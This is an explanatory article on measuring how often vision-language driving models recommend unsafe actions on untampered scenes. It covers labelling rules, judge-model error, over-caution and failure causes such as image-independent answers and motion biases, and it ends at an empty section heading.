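# How often vision-language models recommend unsafe driving actions on ordinary scenes

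## What is an unsafe driving recommendation, and what is its base rate?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Given a picture of the road ahead and asked what the driver should do next, it will recommend an action, such as braking, turning right or maintaining speed. Some of these recommendations are unsafe even on ordinary roads where nobody has tampered with the scene, and the share that are unsafe is the model's base rate. The few researchers who have measured this rate in simulated driving mostly did so because they were studying how much a misleading roadside poster can change a model's recommendations, and they needed a baseline without the poster.

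Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, built one such scene at Clemson University in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A car approaches a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian crosses its path. If the model answers "maintain speed" ten metres from the crosswalk, the pedestrian has about 1.2 seconds before the car arrives, though the same answer would be good advice on an empty road.

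In the second Clemson scene, the car travels at 85 km/h in the right lane of a highway, with a concrete barrier on its right. The researchers count "maintain speed" as one of two safe answers and "turn right" as the dangerous one. Whether an answer is unsafe therefore depends on the picture. The base rate counts inappropriate recommendations, which are recommended actions classed as unsafe in the given picture under a labelling rule the researchers chose.

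### From picture to advice

An image encoder first turns patches of the picture into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Many driving models use a version of CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. One of the models that Clemson tested uses a CLIP version that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. The simulated camera produces images of 1920 by 1080 pixels, so the encoder receives only about 5% as many pixels.

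The language model also works on vectors, but its vectors represent pieces of words, so designers need a way to connect them to the image vectors. With cross-attention, they add layers to the language model that use the image vectors while processing the text. A simpler method is MLP projection, in which a small network converts each image vector into the format of a word vector, so that the picture and question enter the language model as a single sequence. Designers can also use plain text as the connection. One VLM describes the objects that matter, and a second model, which doesn't receive the image, decides from the description. If the first model leaves out a cyclist, the second can't take the cyclist into account.

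The language model then produces its answer piece by piece, and a person or program has to read an action out of it. How hard this is depends on the model. In a training sample from *OmniDrive* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), the driver asks what the next action should be, and why. The answer is a row of coordinates running about 3.4 metres ahead with almost no sideways shift, followed by a reason. A human reader can translate this into "drive slowly straight on", but the answer doesn't contain those words. Other designers restrict the output to a few set actions (speed up, slow down, change lane, stop), which leaves much less to interpret.

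### Adviser, slow reasoner or driver

A driving decision aid is a model whose answer advises a driver, or feeds a planner, on the next driving action. The mildest kind converses with a human. *Dolphins* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversational driving assistant that took an average of 1.34 seconds per answer on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip. At 30 km/h, a car travels 11 metres in that time. If the driver asked a question ten metres before a crosswalk, the answer would arrive after the car had reached it.

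Such assistants remain rare on the road. NVIDIA's *How to Build In-Vehicle AI Agents with NVIDIA* (2026) describes the assistants in most vehicles today as fixed command-response systems, which match a phrase, trigger an action and reset. The description is plausible, though NVIDIA sells hardware meant to replace these systems and so has a reason to make them look dated. Its target response time for a cabin assistant is under half a second. The uses it lists include explaining the surroundings and the behaviour of the car's assistance functions to the driver, which does not extend to recommending the next action.

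In a second role, the VLM works beside a fast planner that steers from moment to moment, and supplies its interpretation of the scene less often. *LeapVAD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites one such system, DriveVLM-Dual, as an example of VLMs in planning pipelines for real-world deployment. LeapVAD also pairs a slow model with a fast one, but divides the work differently. Its slow model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, builds a store of example decisions before the test drives. During the drives, a small language model about five times as fast makes the decisions, and GPT-4o is used only after an accident, to work out what went wrong.

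In the third role, the model drives the car. Developers call such models vision-language-action models because they output movements as well as words. LeMagIT's *CES 2026 : avec Alpamayo-R1, Nvidia veut apprendre aux voitures autonomes à raisonner* describes one that NVIDIA presented in January 2026. It is built around a VLM and generates trajectories, high-level actions and a written trace of its reasoning. A larger version with 34 billion parameters followed. In *Generate Trajectories, Reasoning Traces, and Auto-Labels with NVIDIA Alpamayo 2 Super*, NVIDIA recommends the larger version for development work away from the road, as an offline teacher for other models, an evaluation critic, a source of labelled data or a starting point for customisation.

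In the press release *DeepRoute.ai Presents 40B Vision-Language-Action Foundation Model at NVIDIA GTC 2026* (2026), DeepRoute.ai, a supplier of driving systems, calls its 40-billion-parameter model a "driver" that executes actions in real time. The company says more than 250,000 production vehicles have its systems, but it doesn't say that those vehicles run this model. General-purpose chat models have also driven a car. In *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude*, Walford (2026) reports that three researchers connected leading language models to a rented Toyota Corolla and had them drive it through a course of cones in a parking lot, where the car advanced in short lurches.

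As of October 2026, the evidence consists of developer products, a supplier's claim and a parking-lot experiment. None of it documents a production car in which a VLM's advice on the next action reaches the driver or the planner, but it doesn't rule one out. It also doesn't show what other companies, including Waymo and Li Auto, run.

### Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD

The direct measurements of the base rate come from three research models. Fernandez and colleagues chose them from more than 20 candidates because they use only camera input, have public code and each combine vision and language differently.

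**Dolphins**, the conversational assistant described above, was developed by the University of Wisconsin-Madison, NVIDIA and partners. It uses cross-attention to connect a CLIP encoder to a language model of about seven billion parameters. It takes video or still images and past control signals such as speed, and answers in free-form prose.

**OmniDrive** is a dataset with two models, made by NVIDIA and partner universities. The Clemson group tested Omni-L, the model with the MLP projection. Wang and colleagues designed Omni-L to take several camera views at once, but the Clemson group gave it a single forward view.

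**LeapVAD**, developed mainly at Zhejiang University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses a VLM to describe the critical objects in plain text. A small language model then turns the description into one of a few set actions, twice a second. Before each decision, the system retrieves similar scenes from a memory bank of about 18,000 and adds them to the prompt as examples.

### Frames, trials and loops

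A frame is one still image from a driving video, shown to the model with a question. A trial is one recorded approach or drive, from which the researchers take several frames. In a benign trial, nobody has placed or altered anything to mislead the model. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, ran five benign trials for each model and scene and took 8 to 12 frames from each trial, half a second apart.

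In a closed-loop test, the model's answers control the car. If the model answers "maintain speed" at the crosswalk, the car is four metres closer half a second later, and the next frame shows the result. In an open-loop test, the next frame comes from a recording and is the same whether the model answered "brake" or "accelerate". Ma, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Continuously Learning, Adapting, and Improving*, object to open-loop tests because they compare answers with a dataset and show little about how a driving agent responds to a changing road. Wang and colleagues add that the planning situations are often too simple and that models easily overfit to the recorded expert's path.

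By the definitions here, the Clemson group's base rates are open-loop figures, although the group calls its experiments "closed-loop." The researchers record the approach, sample frames from the recording and collect the model's answer to each frame. They describe no step in which an answer changes the car's course.

### The formula

The base rate is a plain fraction:

base rate = benign frames with an inappropriate recommendation ÷ all benign frames

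Fernandez and colleagues call the base rate the "baseline inappropriate action rate". For example, a benign drive that starts 40 metres before the crosswalk at 30 km/h, with a frame every half second, yields ten frames before the car gets there. Suppose the labelling rule requires braking throughout, and the model answers "brake" in every frame except the eighth, about 11 metres from the crosswalk, where it answers "maintain speed". The base rate for this drive is then 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. With four more ten-frame drives and no further inappropriate answers, the rate across all five drives is 1 ÷ 50, or 2%.

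The base rate counts an unsafe recommendation at 40 metres the same as one at 11 metres, though the second leaves far less time to correct it. Longer trials also weigh more than short ones because the formula pools all frames. One unsafe recommendation in a trial of 8 frames and none in a trial of 12 give 1 ÷ 20, or 5%, while averaging the two trials' rates would give 6.25%. A model that answered "brake" to every picture would score 0% at the crosswalk, even though it would be useless on an open road.

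### Benchmark error, attack success and crashes

Published figures on how often VLMs get driving wrong are mostly benchmark scores. *Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 6,650 multiple-choice questions about driving photographs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the best at picking the optimal action, with 57% right. The remaining 43% is not a base rate for unsafe recommendations, because a second-best action is often harmless. For example, slowing down a little when the answer key says "carry on" is marked wrong but usually endangers nobody. The mix of scenes also differs from ordinary driving. Tang and colleagues removed near-identical images, although successive frames of a real drive are nearly identical, and about a quarter of their questions concern scenes that expert raters judged high-risk.

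The attack success rate is more like the base rate, because it can also be a share of frames. However, those frames come from drives with an adversarial patch in view, a pattern designed to change the model's output, and only the answer that the attacker wanted counts as a hit. In the Clemson comparison of the three models, Fernandez and colleagues report attack success rates of 73.5% to 76.0% and base rates of 3.8% to 6.3%. In the transferability paper, Fernandez and colleagues also use "baseline" for the success of a patch against the model for which they made it, so the 76.0% baseline for Dolphins at the crosswalk is an attack success rate, not a base rate.

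A crash rate counts collisions, usually per kilometre or per trip, and advice is only one of the things that lead to a collision. The model may answer "maintain speed" at 36 metres but "brake" at 32, which still leaves the car enough room to stop, or a human driver may ignore the bad answer. A model with a low base rate on recorded frames can also still cause collisions once its own decisions determine where the car goes. When NVIDIA moved its 34-billion-parameter model from recorded samples to closed-loop simulation on 913 reconstructed scenes, the tests revealed collisions and close encounters that the open-loop measures had missed, according to the summary on its page.

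## Who decides that a recommendation is inappropriate?

The researchers who run the test decide by choosing a labelling rule. A different rule can give a different rate of inappropriate recommendations for the same model on the same drive.

### Labelling rules in use

The Clemson base rates use the simplest rule, a fixed list of unsafe actions for each scene. At the crosswalk, Fernandez and colleagues name "accelerate" and "maintain speed" as unsafe and "brake" as the right answer. On the highway, the list contains only right turns, and both "accelerate" and "maintain speed" count as safe. Once the answers are sorted into actions, anyone can apply such a list and get the same count.

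The list leaves out some actions that could be dangerous. "Turn left" at the crosswalk could send the car into oncoming traffic, but the group labels it neither safe nor unsafe. The same is true of "brake" on the highway. These gaps make sense in an attack study, because the unsafe actions on the list are the ones the misleading poster was meant to provoke. But a model can make other mistakes when nobody is attacking it, and a base rate built on the list could miss them.

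Another rule is to treat the human driver's choice as correct. *DriveAction* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this rule for a benchmark built at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. Test users of the company's production cars recorded 2,610 driving situations across 148 cities. The labels are what those drivers did at the time, sorted into categories such as changing lane or decelerating. Reviewers then removed accidental inputs, abrupt stops with nothing in the way, and illegal moves such as crossing a solid line.

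This rule supplies a label for any recorded scene, without anyone having to think of the dangers in advance. But as with *Drive-P2D*, a wrong answer can be harmless. In one DriveAction question, there are vehicles ahead and the left lane is more open. The correct answer is to change to the left lane, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose to keep going straight. That counts as an error, although a driver who stays behind slower traffic will usually just arrive later. (The option that GPT-4.1 picked also gave a reason, that no vehicles were blocking the way. The false reason is arguably more worrying than the action.)

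Hao and colleagues tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025. The models chose the right action on 97.8% to 99.5% of questions about moving obstacles, but on only 54.8% to 71.1% of questions about efficiency, such as whether to overtake. Hao and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign of conservative strategies that put avoiding collisions first. If every disagreement with the driver counted as an unsafe recommendation, missed chances to overtake could easily outnumber dangerous answers. Accuracy on traffic lights ranged from 52.5% to 88.0%. Those results are harder to interpret because a wrong answer could mean driving through a red light or waiting at a green one, and the accuracy figure doesn't separate the two.

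Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for Negative Data*, separate danger from poor driving by using three classes:

- UNSAFE: the action would probably lead to a collision, a rule violation or a hazardous interaction.
- SAFE: the action is legal and physically safe, but a reasonable driver wouldn't choose it.
- REASONABLE: the action is safe and a reasonable driver would probably choose it.

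Human labellers saw a front-camera image and a short description of each scene, then put each of ten possible actions into one of these classes. The final benchmark has 1,275 scene-action pairs, 425 in each class. Under this rule, staying behind the slow traffic would probably count as SAFE, and so would many of the unnecessary stops that a fixed list leaves out. The base rate would then be the UNSAFE share, reported alongside the SAFE share. The drawbacks are that people have to judge every scene and that what a "reasonable driver" would do is partly a matter of opinion.

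All of these rules assume that the model recommends one action, but advice to a driver often contains several, such as slowing down and keeping a greater distance. In *BD-HazardVLM*, Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues (2026) therefore define the correct answer as a set of actions. They collected 500 pictures of roads in Bangladesh and chose one or more defensive actions for each from a fixed vocabulary. They asked three small open models to choose actions in the same way.

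A set can be partly right, so the score depends on how much credit a partial match gets. Suppose the reference set is "slow down", "keep distance" and "watch for hidden road users", and the model answers "slow down" and "prepare to brake". Under exact matching, the model scores zero. Under an any-overlap rule, it gets full marks because one action matches. Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared actions by the number of different actions in the two sets combined, which here gives 1 ÷ 4, or 25%. Al Maruf and colleagues report all three scores for the same answers:

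| Model | Exact match | Any overlap | Mean Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.6% | 66.6% | 22.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.4% | 70.6% | 25.8% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.6 | 1.0% | 73.2% | 29.9% |

The failure rate is above 98% when only exact matches count and between 27% and 33% when any overlap counts as a match. The ranking of the models also changes, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B first on exact matches and last on the other two scores.

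These failure rates don't measure how often models give unsafe advice. A model that leaves out "keep distance" hasn't recommended anything dangerous, but exact matching marks it wrong. If any overlap with the reference set counts as correct, a model that adds a risky lane change to "slow down" can still pass. The decimal places also make the reference sets look more reliable than they are. Four undergraduates each labelled a quarter of the pictures, and two of them then reviewed all 500, including their own. Al Maruf and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't say how often independent labellers would have agreed.

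### Getting an action out of free text

Before applying any of these rules, researchers have to identify the action the model recommended. This is harder when the model answers in sentences, as *Dolphins* and Omni-L do.

One method is to search the answer for keywords. Fernandez and colleagues use it to check whether a model has noticed the important object in a scene. At the crosswalk they look for "pedestrian", "person", "walker" or "crossing", and on the highway for "barrier", "wall", "concrete" or "guard rail". A plain keyword search would count "no pedestrian is visible" as a detection. It would also count "the car is approaching a crossing", which doesn't mention a person.

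Actions would cause the same problem. "There is no need to brake" contains the word "brake", so a keyword search could count an unsafe answer as safe. "Maintain speed, but brake if the pedestrian steps out" contains two actions, and somebody has to decide which one to score.

The Clemson group doesn't explain in detail how it read actions from the answers. In the transferability paper, Fernandez and colleagues say they normalised the outputs with a CLIP text encoder to score the three models consistently. The encoder turns each answer into a vector, which researchers can then compare with the vector of a reference sentence. This handles different wordings better than a keyword search does. However, two long sentences about the same pedestrian and crosswalk may get similar vectors even if one ends in "brake" and the other in "maintain speed". The group gives no cut-off for matching an answer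 to an action and reports no check of the results against human readers. Because the group's base rates are low, a few misread answers could shift a rate noticeably.

Forced choice avoids most of this. Hao and colleagues ask only multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, so the model answers with a letter or with "true" or "false". But the options can help the model. One question gives the car's speed as about 81 km/h and the ideal speed as 100 km/h, and asks what the driver should do. One option is to change lanes to the right "to avoid the construction area ahead", which hints to a model that has overlooked the construction area that there may be one. GPT-4.1 still got this question wrong when it had no further information about the scene. The options also limit the mistakes a model can make, since it can't recommend accelerating if that isn't one of them.

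A fixed vocabulary without lettered options is an intermediate case, and it introduces formatting errors. Al Maruf and colleagues asked their models to classify the risk in each picture as immediate, latent, both or absent. In 215 of its 500 first answers (43%), MiniCPM-V-4.6 wrote "both immediate and latent" instead of the permitted "both". The meaning was clear, but without a retry the program that read the answers would have rejected them as invalid. The researchers gave this model one retry to fix its formatting, with no new information about the picture.

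Researchers can also use another model to judge the answer. This handles long and conditional sentences well, but the judging model makes errors of its own. Patrikar and colleagues measured these errors by having OpenAI's GPT-4o assign actions to the three classes. Without examples of similar scenes, GPT-4o correctly labeled 72% of the UNSAFE actions, but it also labeled 37% of the REASONABLE actions as UNSAFE.

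For a base rate, the false alarms are the bigger problem, because most recommendations on ordinary roads are presumably fine. Suppose that 5% of a model's recommendations are unsafe, that the rest are REASONABLE, and that the judge makes the same errors as GPT-4o did. The measured rate is then

0.72 × 5% + 0.37 × 95% ≈ 39%.

The judge would put the base rate at 39% when the true rate is 5%, an almost eightfold overstatement. Researchers who know the judge's error rates can correct for this, but a small mistake in those rates can change the result substantially. If the judge wrongly flags 36% of the good recommendations and the researchers assume 37%, they will calculate a base rate of about 2.3%, less than half the true one.

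Giving the judge more information doesn't necessarily fix this. When Patrikar and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of similar drives and real crashes, it recognised 53% of the REASONABLE actions, up from 24%, but it now found only 50% of the UNSAFE ones. They suspect that GPT-4o treated the lack of a closely matching crash report as weak evidence that an action was safe. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may well judge better, but someone would have to test them against human labels before relying on them. For a study as small as the Clemson ones, with 40 to 60 benign frames per model and scene, it would be simpler for two people to read every answer.

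### "Maintain speed" at 40 metres and at 10

Even a perfectly extracted action can be hard to label, because the danger depends on how much room the car has left. The distance a car needs to stop is

stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2a),

where v is the speed, t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration. The Clemson car approaches the crosswalk at 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second. With a reaction time of one second and moderate braking at 3 m/s², it travels 8.3 metres before the brakes are applied and another 11.6 metres while braking, about 20 metres in total.

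If the model answers "maintain speed" at 40 metres, it still has 2.4 seconds before it must recommend braking. The answer may even be right, because the car needs 4.8 seconds to reach the crosswalk. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers almost 7 metres in that time, which could be enough to clear the car's path. At 10 metres, the same answer is dangerous. Even a driver who first hears "brake" at that distance can't stop in time, since the car will be less than two metres from the crosswalk when the one-second reaction time is over. To prevent the collision, the model had to recommend braking at least 10 metres earlier.

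A fixed list that requires "brake" throughout the approach ignores this. Take the ten-frame drive from the previous section, which starts 40 metres from the crosswalk and has a frame every half second. Suppose the model answers "maintain speed" in the first four frames and "brake" from the fifth onwards, at about 23 metres. A driver who follows this advice stops about three metres before the crosswalk. Under the fixed list, four of the ten recommendations are still inappropriate, a base rate of 40%. If a human driver would have started braking one frame earlier, comparing the model's answers with that driver's actions gives one error, or 10%. A rule that counts "maintain speed" as unsafe only when the car is within its stopping distance of the crosswalk gives 0%.

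The stopping-distance rule looks like the best of the three for this scene, but it also depends on assumptions about braking and delay. With hard braking at 6 m/s², the car stops in 14 metres. At the gentler rate, a planner with no human reaction time needs about 12 metres. If the advice takes 1.34 seconds to arrive, as it did on average with *Dolphins*, a human driver needs 31 metres. Speed matters even more, because braking distance grows with its square. At the 85 km/h of the highway scene, the stopping distance is about 117 metres.

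Researchers also need to know the speed and the distance, and a single photograph doesn't show the car's speed. Al Maruf and colleagues note that speed could change the right judgement of a picture, so their labels for timing and severity aren't estimates of the time to a collision. Hao and colleagues include the car's speed in their prompts. Speed and distance are readily available in a simulator, so the Clemson group could relabel its crosswalk frames by stopping distance without running the models again.

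### Counting over-caution

A model that answers "brake" to every picture has a 0% rate of inappropriate recommendations at the crosswalk, but its rate on the highway depends on how one reads the list of actions. For the highway, Fernandez and colleagues name two safe actions and one unsafe action, a right turn. If only the right turn counts as inappropriate, the model's rate is 0% there too, and it does better than all three models that the group tested. If every action except the two safe ones counts as inappropriate, its rate on the highway is 100%.

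Neither figure describes the model well. Braking for no reason at 85 km/h can cause a rear-end collision, but steering into a concrete barrier is worse. Patrikar and colleagues point out that staying stopped is the safest policy but isn't competent driving. Their SAFE class would catch some of this, but it can be too generous. In an example from their prompt, a temporary stop to assess the surroundings counts as SAFE even though vehicles are behind the car on both sides.

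It's better to count over-caution separately, as advice to brake, stop or worry where a competent driver would carry on:

over-caution rate = frames with needlessly cautious advice ÷ frames in which a competent driver would carry on.

The rate of inappropriate braking recommendations should be a share of the frames where braking would be wrong. The crosswalk scene has few such frames, or none, because a pedestrian is crossing and braking is usually right. The benign highway drives would be a much better source. Fernandez and colleagues already have the models' answers to those frames and could report how many were "brake".

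Two studies suggest that this count wouldn't be zero. Al Maruf and colleagues found that their models often recommended broadly safe actions, such as slowing down and preparing to brake, but had trouble choosing more specific ones. Hao and colleagues examined GPT-4.1's mistakes and found that it generally chose to stop and wait at traffic lights when it had no extra information about the scene. A list of unsafe actions wouldn't include most of these answers.

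An earlier experiment at Clemson included no ordinary driving. The researchers used ten videos of real crashes, five involving Teslas with partial automation and five involving human drivers. They showed two general-purpose VLMs, LLaVA-7B and MoE-LLaVA, six frames per second of video and had them choose between accelerating, braking, turning left, turning right and staying on course. In the five videos with human drivers, LLaVA-7B detected the potential crash an average of 1.13 seconds before the driver did, and MoE-LLaVA 1.33 seconds before.

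A second or more would be a valuable head start if the models had really recognised the danger. But the researchers accepted some remarks as detections that a model could make on almost any drive. In one video, a Tesla fails to stop for an overturned truck. The researchers judged the twelfth frame the best moment to detect the danger, but they credited LLaVA-7B with detecting it in the second frame, where the model said that there was a truck ahead on the highway. In another video, where a Tesla drifts out of its lane, they counted a comment about a road sign as the detection.

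All ten videos end in a crash, so no warning could turn out to be false. A model that answered "brake" to the first frame of every video would have responded at least as early as the driver each time.

To account for timing, the researchers defined a point of no return, the last moment at which the driver can still avoid the collision, and gave less credit for acting long before it. They calculated this moment as distance divided by speed, which is the time until impact. At 30 km/h and 20 metres, that gives 2.4 seconds, but a driver who starts to brake after 2.3 seconds is less than a metre from the crash. Unless the reaction time in their calculation also covers braking, warnings that come too late can therefore count as timely. The penalty for early action doesn't reveal false alarms, because the researchers calculated it only for drives that ended in a crash. To measure false alarms, they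 would have had to ask the same models the same question about drives where nothing happened.

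## How do the models go wrong when nobody is attacking them?

A VLM that recommends "maintain speed" in front of a pedestrian may correct itself in the next frame, half a second later. But if the cause of the mistake persists, it may repeat the answer until the car reaches the crosswalk. Researchers have found both brief and persistent causes in scenes that nobody has tampered with. In most of their experiments, they asked models what was in a scene or how it was moving, and they asked for the next action in only some. The results help explain unsafe recommendations but don't measure how often they occur on ordinary drives.

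### Answers that don't depend on the picture

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues tested 12 models on DriveBench, a benchmark of 20,498 questions and answers about street scenes. They used 17 settings: clean images, 15 kinds of degraded image (fog, darkness, motion blur and so on) and a completely black image. The black image left the model with only the text of the question, which is a way to check whether it uses the picture.

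Some of the multiple-choice questions give the position of an object in the camera image and ask whether it is going ahead, turning left or turning right. People who took a sample of the test got 93.3% of these questions right. The models did much worse, and several did no better with the image than without it:

| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
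| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2-VL-72B and Phi-3 got much worse without the image, so they were either using it or reacting to its absence. Phi-3's 17.5% is well below the 33% expected from random guesses among three options, and the model may often have declined to choose. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

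A model can guess well without an image because the question contains clues. In one example, a model infers from coordinates near the centre of the frame that the object is probably a vehicle on the road and most likely going ahead.

Such guesses look competent when one answer is much more common than the others. Xie and colleagues drew their questions from DriveLM, an earlier dataset in which "going ahead" is the correct answer to about 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's own future movement. A program that always printed "going ahead" would get that share right without looking at anything. If three answers were equally common, it would get 33%.

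Xie and colleagues resampled the questions to balance the answers, but apparently not completely. LLaVA-1.5 consistently answered "going ahead" to the questions about objects, whatever the picture showed, and its 13B version scored 50.0% with and without images, so presumably about half of the correct answers were still "going ahead". If so, GPT-4o's 59.0% is only nine points better than always giving that answer. On the rebalanced questions about the car's own movement, the seven models in the table scored between 23.0% and 36.5% with clean images, compared with 69.5% for people. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 23.0% with the image and 36.5% without it.

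The questions closest to a driving recommendation are about what action the car should take. The models answered them in free text, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the answers. GPT-4o averaged 75.8 points with clean images and 73.2 with black images. *Dolphins*, one of the three models in the Clemson comparison, averaged 52.9 with clean images and 61.0 with black ones. A model can score well without using the image because some answers fit many scenes. For example, one sample answer from the benchmark, that the car "might keep going but at a lower speed", would be reasonable advice on many city streets.

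The result for Dolphins doesn't prove that the model ignored the Clemson scenes. Its developers trained it mainly on driving footage that differs from DriveBench's, and the grading model may give high scores to safe-sounding generalities. An easy test would be to ask Dolphins the crosswalk question again with black frames and see whether its answers change.

A model that defaults to one answer whatever the image shows can make sustained errors. If it always recommends "maintain speed", it will be right in every frame of the Clemson highway scene and wrong in every frame at the crosswalk. On a long ordinary drive, where maintaining speed is usually right, its base rate of unsafe recommendations would be low, but the errors would come exactly when the car has to brake. A model that defaults to "slow down" would be over-cautious.

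Changing the prompt can at least make models say they are unsure. When Xie and colleagues named the type of image damage in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy on moving objects fell by about 8 points for snow and 13 points for darkness. Models that lost accuracy this way sometimes replied that they couldn't determine the movement from the image. Such replies lower a test score, but they are arguably better for a driver than a confident guess.

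Training on driving questions has helped less than hoped. After training on DriveLM's questions, one model averaged 68.7 points for its recommended actions with clean images and 65.2 with black ones. Xie and colleagues conclude that the training mostly taught the model the expected form of an answer.

### Different answers to the same question

Even when a model uses the picture, it may not give the same answer every time. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, had annotators write about 2,700 four-option questions on driving videos. They showed the models the relevant picture and asked each question four times, changing only the order of the options.

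GPT-4o chose the right option 76.2% of the time in a single round, but did so in all four rounds on only 66.1% of the questions. On the same two measures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 79.1% and 69.1%, and CogVLM, an older open model, scored 53.1% and 29.3%.

Guessing accounts for much of this. Suppose that GPT-4o knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses among the four options on the rest. Then

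k + (1 − k) ÷ 4 = 76.2%,

so k is about 68.3%. A guess is right four times in a row only once in 256 attempts, so GPT-4o should be right in all four rounds on about 68.4% of the questions. The measured 66.1% isn't far below that. For CogVLM, the same calculation predicts 37.7%, well above the measured 29.3%, so it must also have wavered on questions where it did better than a blind guess.

Chang and colleagues attribute the drop largely to random guessing in one part of the paper, but elsewhere they say a shift in the model's preferences fits it better. The test can't fully separate the two explanations. Because the right answer's position keeps changing, a model that picks the first option whenever it is unsure would show the same drop as one that guesses at random.

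These questions concern things like the speed limit or the colour of a car, and during a drive the picture changes while the wording stays the same. Still, if reordering four options can change an answer, a slightly different view of the road may change it too. The errors would then be scattered, as in "brake", "brake", "maintain speed", "brake". They could be dangerous or over-cautious, but the model would often answer correctly on the next frame.

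Chang and colleagues tried to make a model more consistent by training it to describe future frames of a video from the earlier ones. The gap between single-round and four-round accuracy shrank from 10.0 to 8.3 points, mostly because single-round accuracy fell from 73.5% to 72.3%. Four-round accuracy rose only from 63.5% to 64.0%.

Models can also give the same answer to pictures that need different ones. Tang and colleagues built 60 pairs of nearly identical driving photographs and asked models for the best action in each. The 7B version of LLaVA was right on 44.6% of the individual photographs but never on both in a pair. If its successes had been independent, it would have been right on both in about 20% of the pairs (0.446²).

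The best action probably differed within many pairs, and the model failed to notice the detail that mattered. On a real road, the same weakness could make a model keep answering "maintain speed" after a pedestrian has stepped off the kerb. The 72B version of LLaVA did best, with both answers right in 21.4% of the pairs, close to the 23% expected if getting one answer right had no bearing on getting the other right.

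### Motion and order

A single picture often doesn't show whether a pedestrian is stepping into the road or back onto the pavement. A model could work this out by comparing several frames, but video models have trouble with much simpler comparisons.

Sreeram, Aasi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Temporal Gap*, tested whether six open models could tell how a car was moving. They made 1,200 videos in the CARLA simulator, 200 for each of six motions, filmed from outside the car and with a stationary object for reference. The questions offered two choices, such as forward or backward. The models gave the right answer in the following shares of the videos:

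| Model | Forward | Backward | Speeding up | Slowing down | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 100% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% | 18.5% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2-VL | 100% | 0% | 27.5% | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 100% | 0% | 99.5% | 3.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 100% | 0% | 99% | 13% | 23% | 97% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 100% | 0% | 98.5% | 10.5% | 39% | 95% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 8.5% | 90.5% |

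None of the models recognised a single reversing car. Their average accuracy on forward and backward motion was 50% because they always answered "forward", not because they guessed at random.

Cars rarely reverse, so this bias would seldom matter on the road. The results for slowing down are more worrying. Four of the six models were wrong in at least 87% of the videos in which the car was slowing down, while MiniCPM-V 4.5 answered "slowing down" every time. Sreeram and colleagues found similar biases in 60 real videos filmed from inside a car, but those results carry less weight because there were only ten videos per motion.

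A fixed bias like this produces sustained errors, since the model keeps giving the same wrong answer when shown more frames of the same motion. A model that wrongly reports that the car is already slowing down may fail to recommend braking when it's needed, while one that wrongly reports acceleration may recommend braking too often. Sreeram and colleagues didn't ask for recommendations, so their results can't show whether the bias would lead to too little braking advice or too much.

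The models encode more information about motion than their answers show. Sreeram and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier, to identify motion from the vectors that each model's image-processing stage passes to its language model. Using Qwen2.5-VL's vectors, the probe correctly distinguished forward from backward motion in 78 of 80 new videos, although the model itself had missed every reversing car. Using MiniCPM-V 4.5's vectors, it was correct on all 80.

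In these models, the information apparently reaches the language model but has little effect on its output. Other models lose some of it earlier. For InternVL 3.5, the probe's accuracy fell from 100% to 65% after the step that compresses the image vectors for the language model.

Sreeram and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the probes on single frames or on frames in shuffled order, so the probes may have picked up some difference in the appearance of the simulated scenes instead of the motion.

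Better prompts helped some models with some motions. After seeing one labelled example of each motion, Qwen3-VL recognised 68.8% of the videos in which the car was slowing down, up from 13%. It still failed on almost all the reversing cars. Adding instructions to reason step by step lowered its recognition of slowing down to 45.7%.

Training worked much better. Sreeram and colleagues adjusted a small number of added parameters in each model, using 320 videos per pair of motions. Accuracy on new videos reached at least 96% for every model and pair, except VideoLLaMA2 on speeding up and slowing down (82.5%). The models can evidently learn to distinguish the motions, but the training turned the task into a choice between two labels, and it is unclear whether the models' driving advice would improve.

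Good advice also depends on what will happen next. Chang and colleagues gave models five seconds of video and asked about the scene up to 12 seconds later. They again counted an answer only if it was right in every round. GPT-4o's accuracy was 66.1% when it had the actual picture, but fell to 59.1% for questions about one second ahead, 41.1% for four seconds and 31.6% for 12 seconds.

Some of this loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict every car that will come into view. But when the car is 40 metres from the Clemson crosswalk, a model has to predict where the pedestrian will be almost five seconds later to judge whether "maintain speed" is safe. Training on future frames raised accuracy from 48.2% to 50.7% at four seconds and from 38.1% to 43.6% at twelve seconds.

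### The right object and the wrong action

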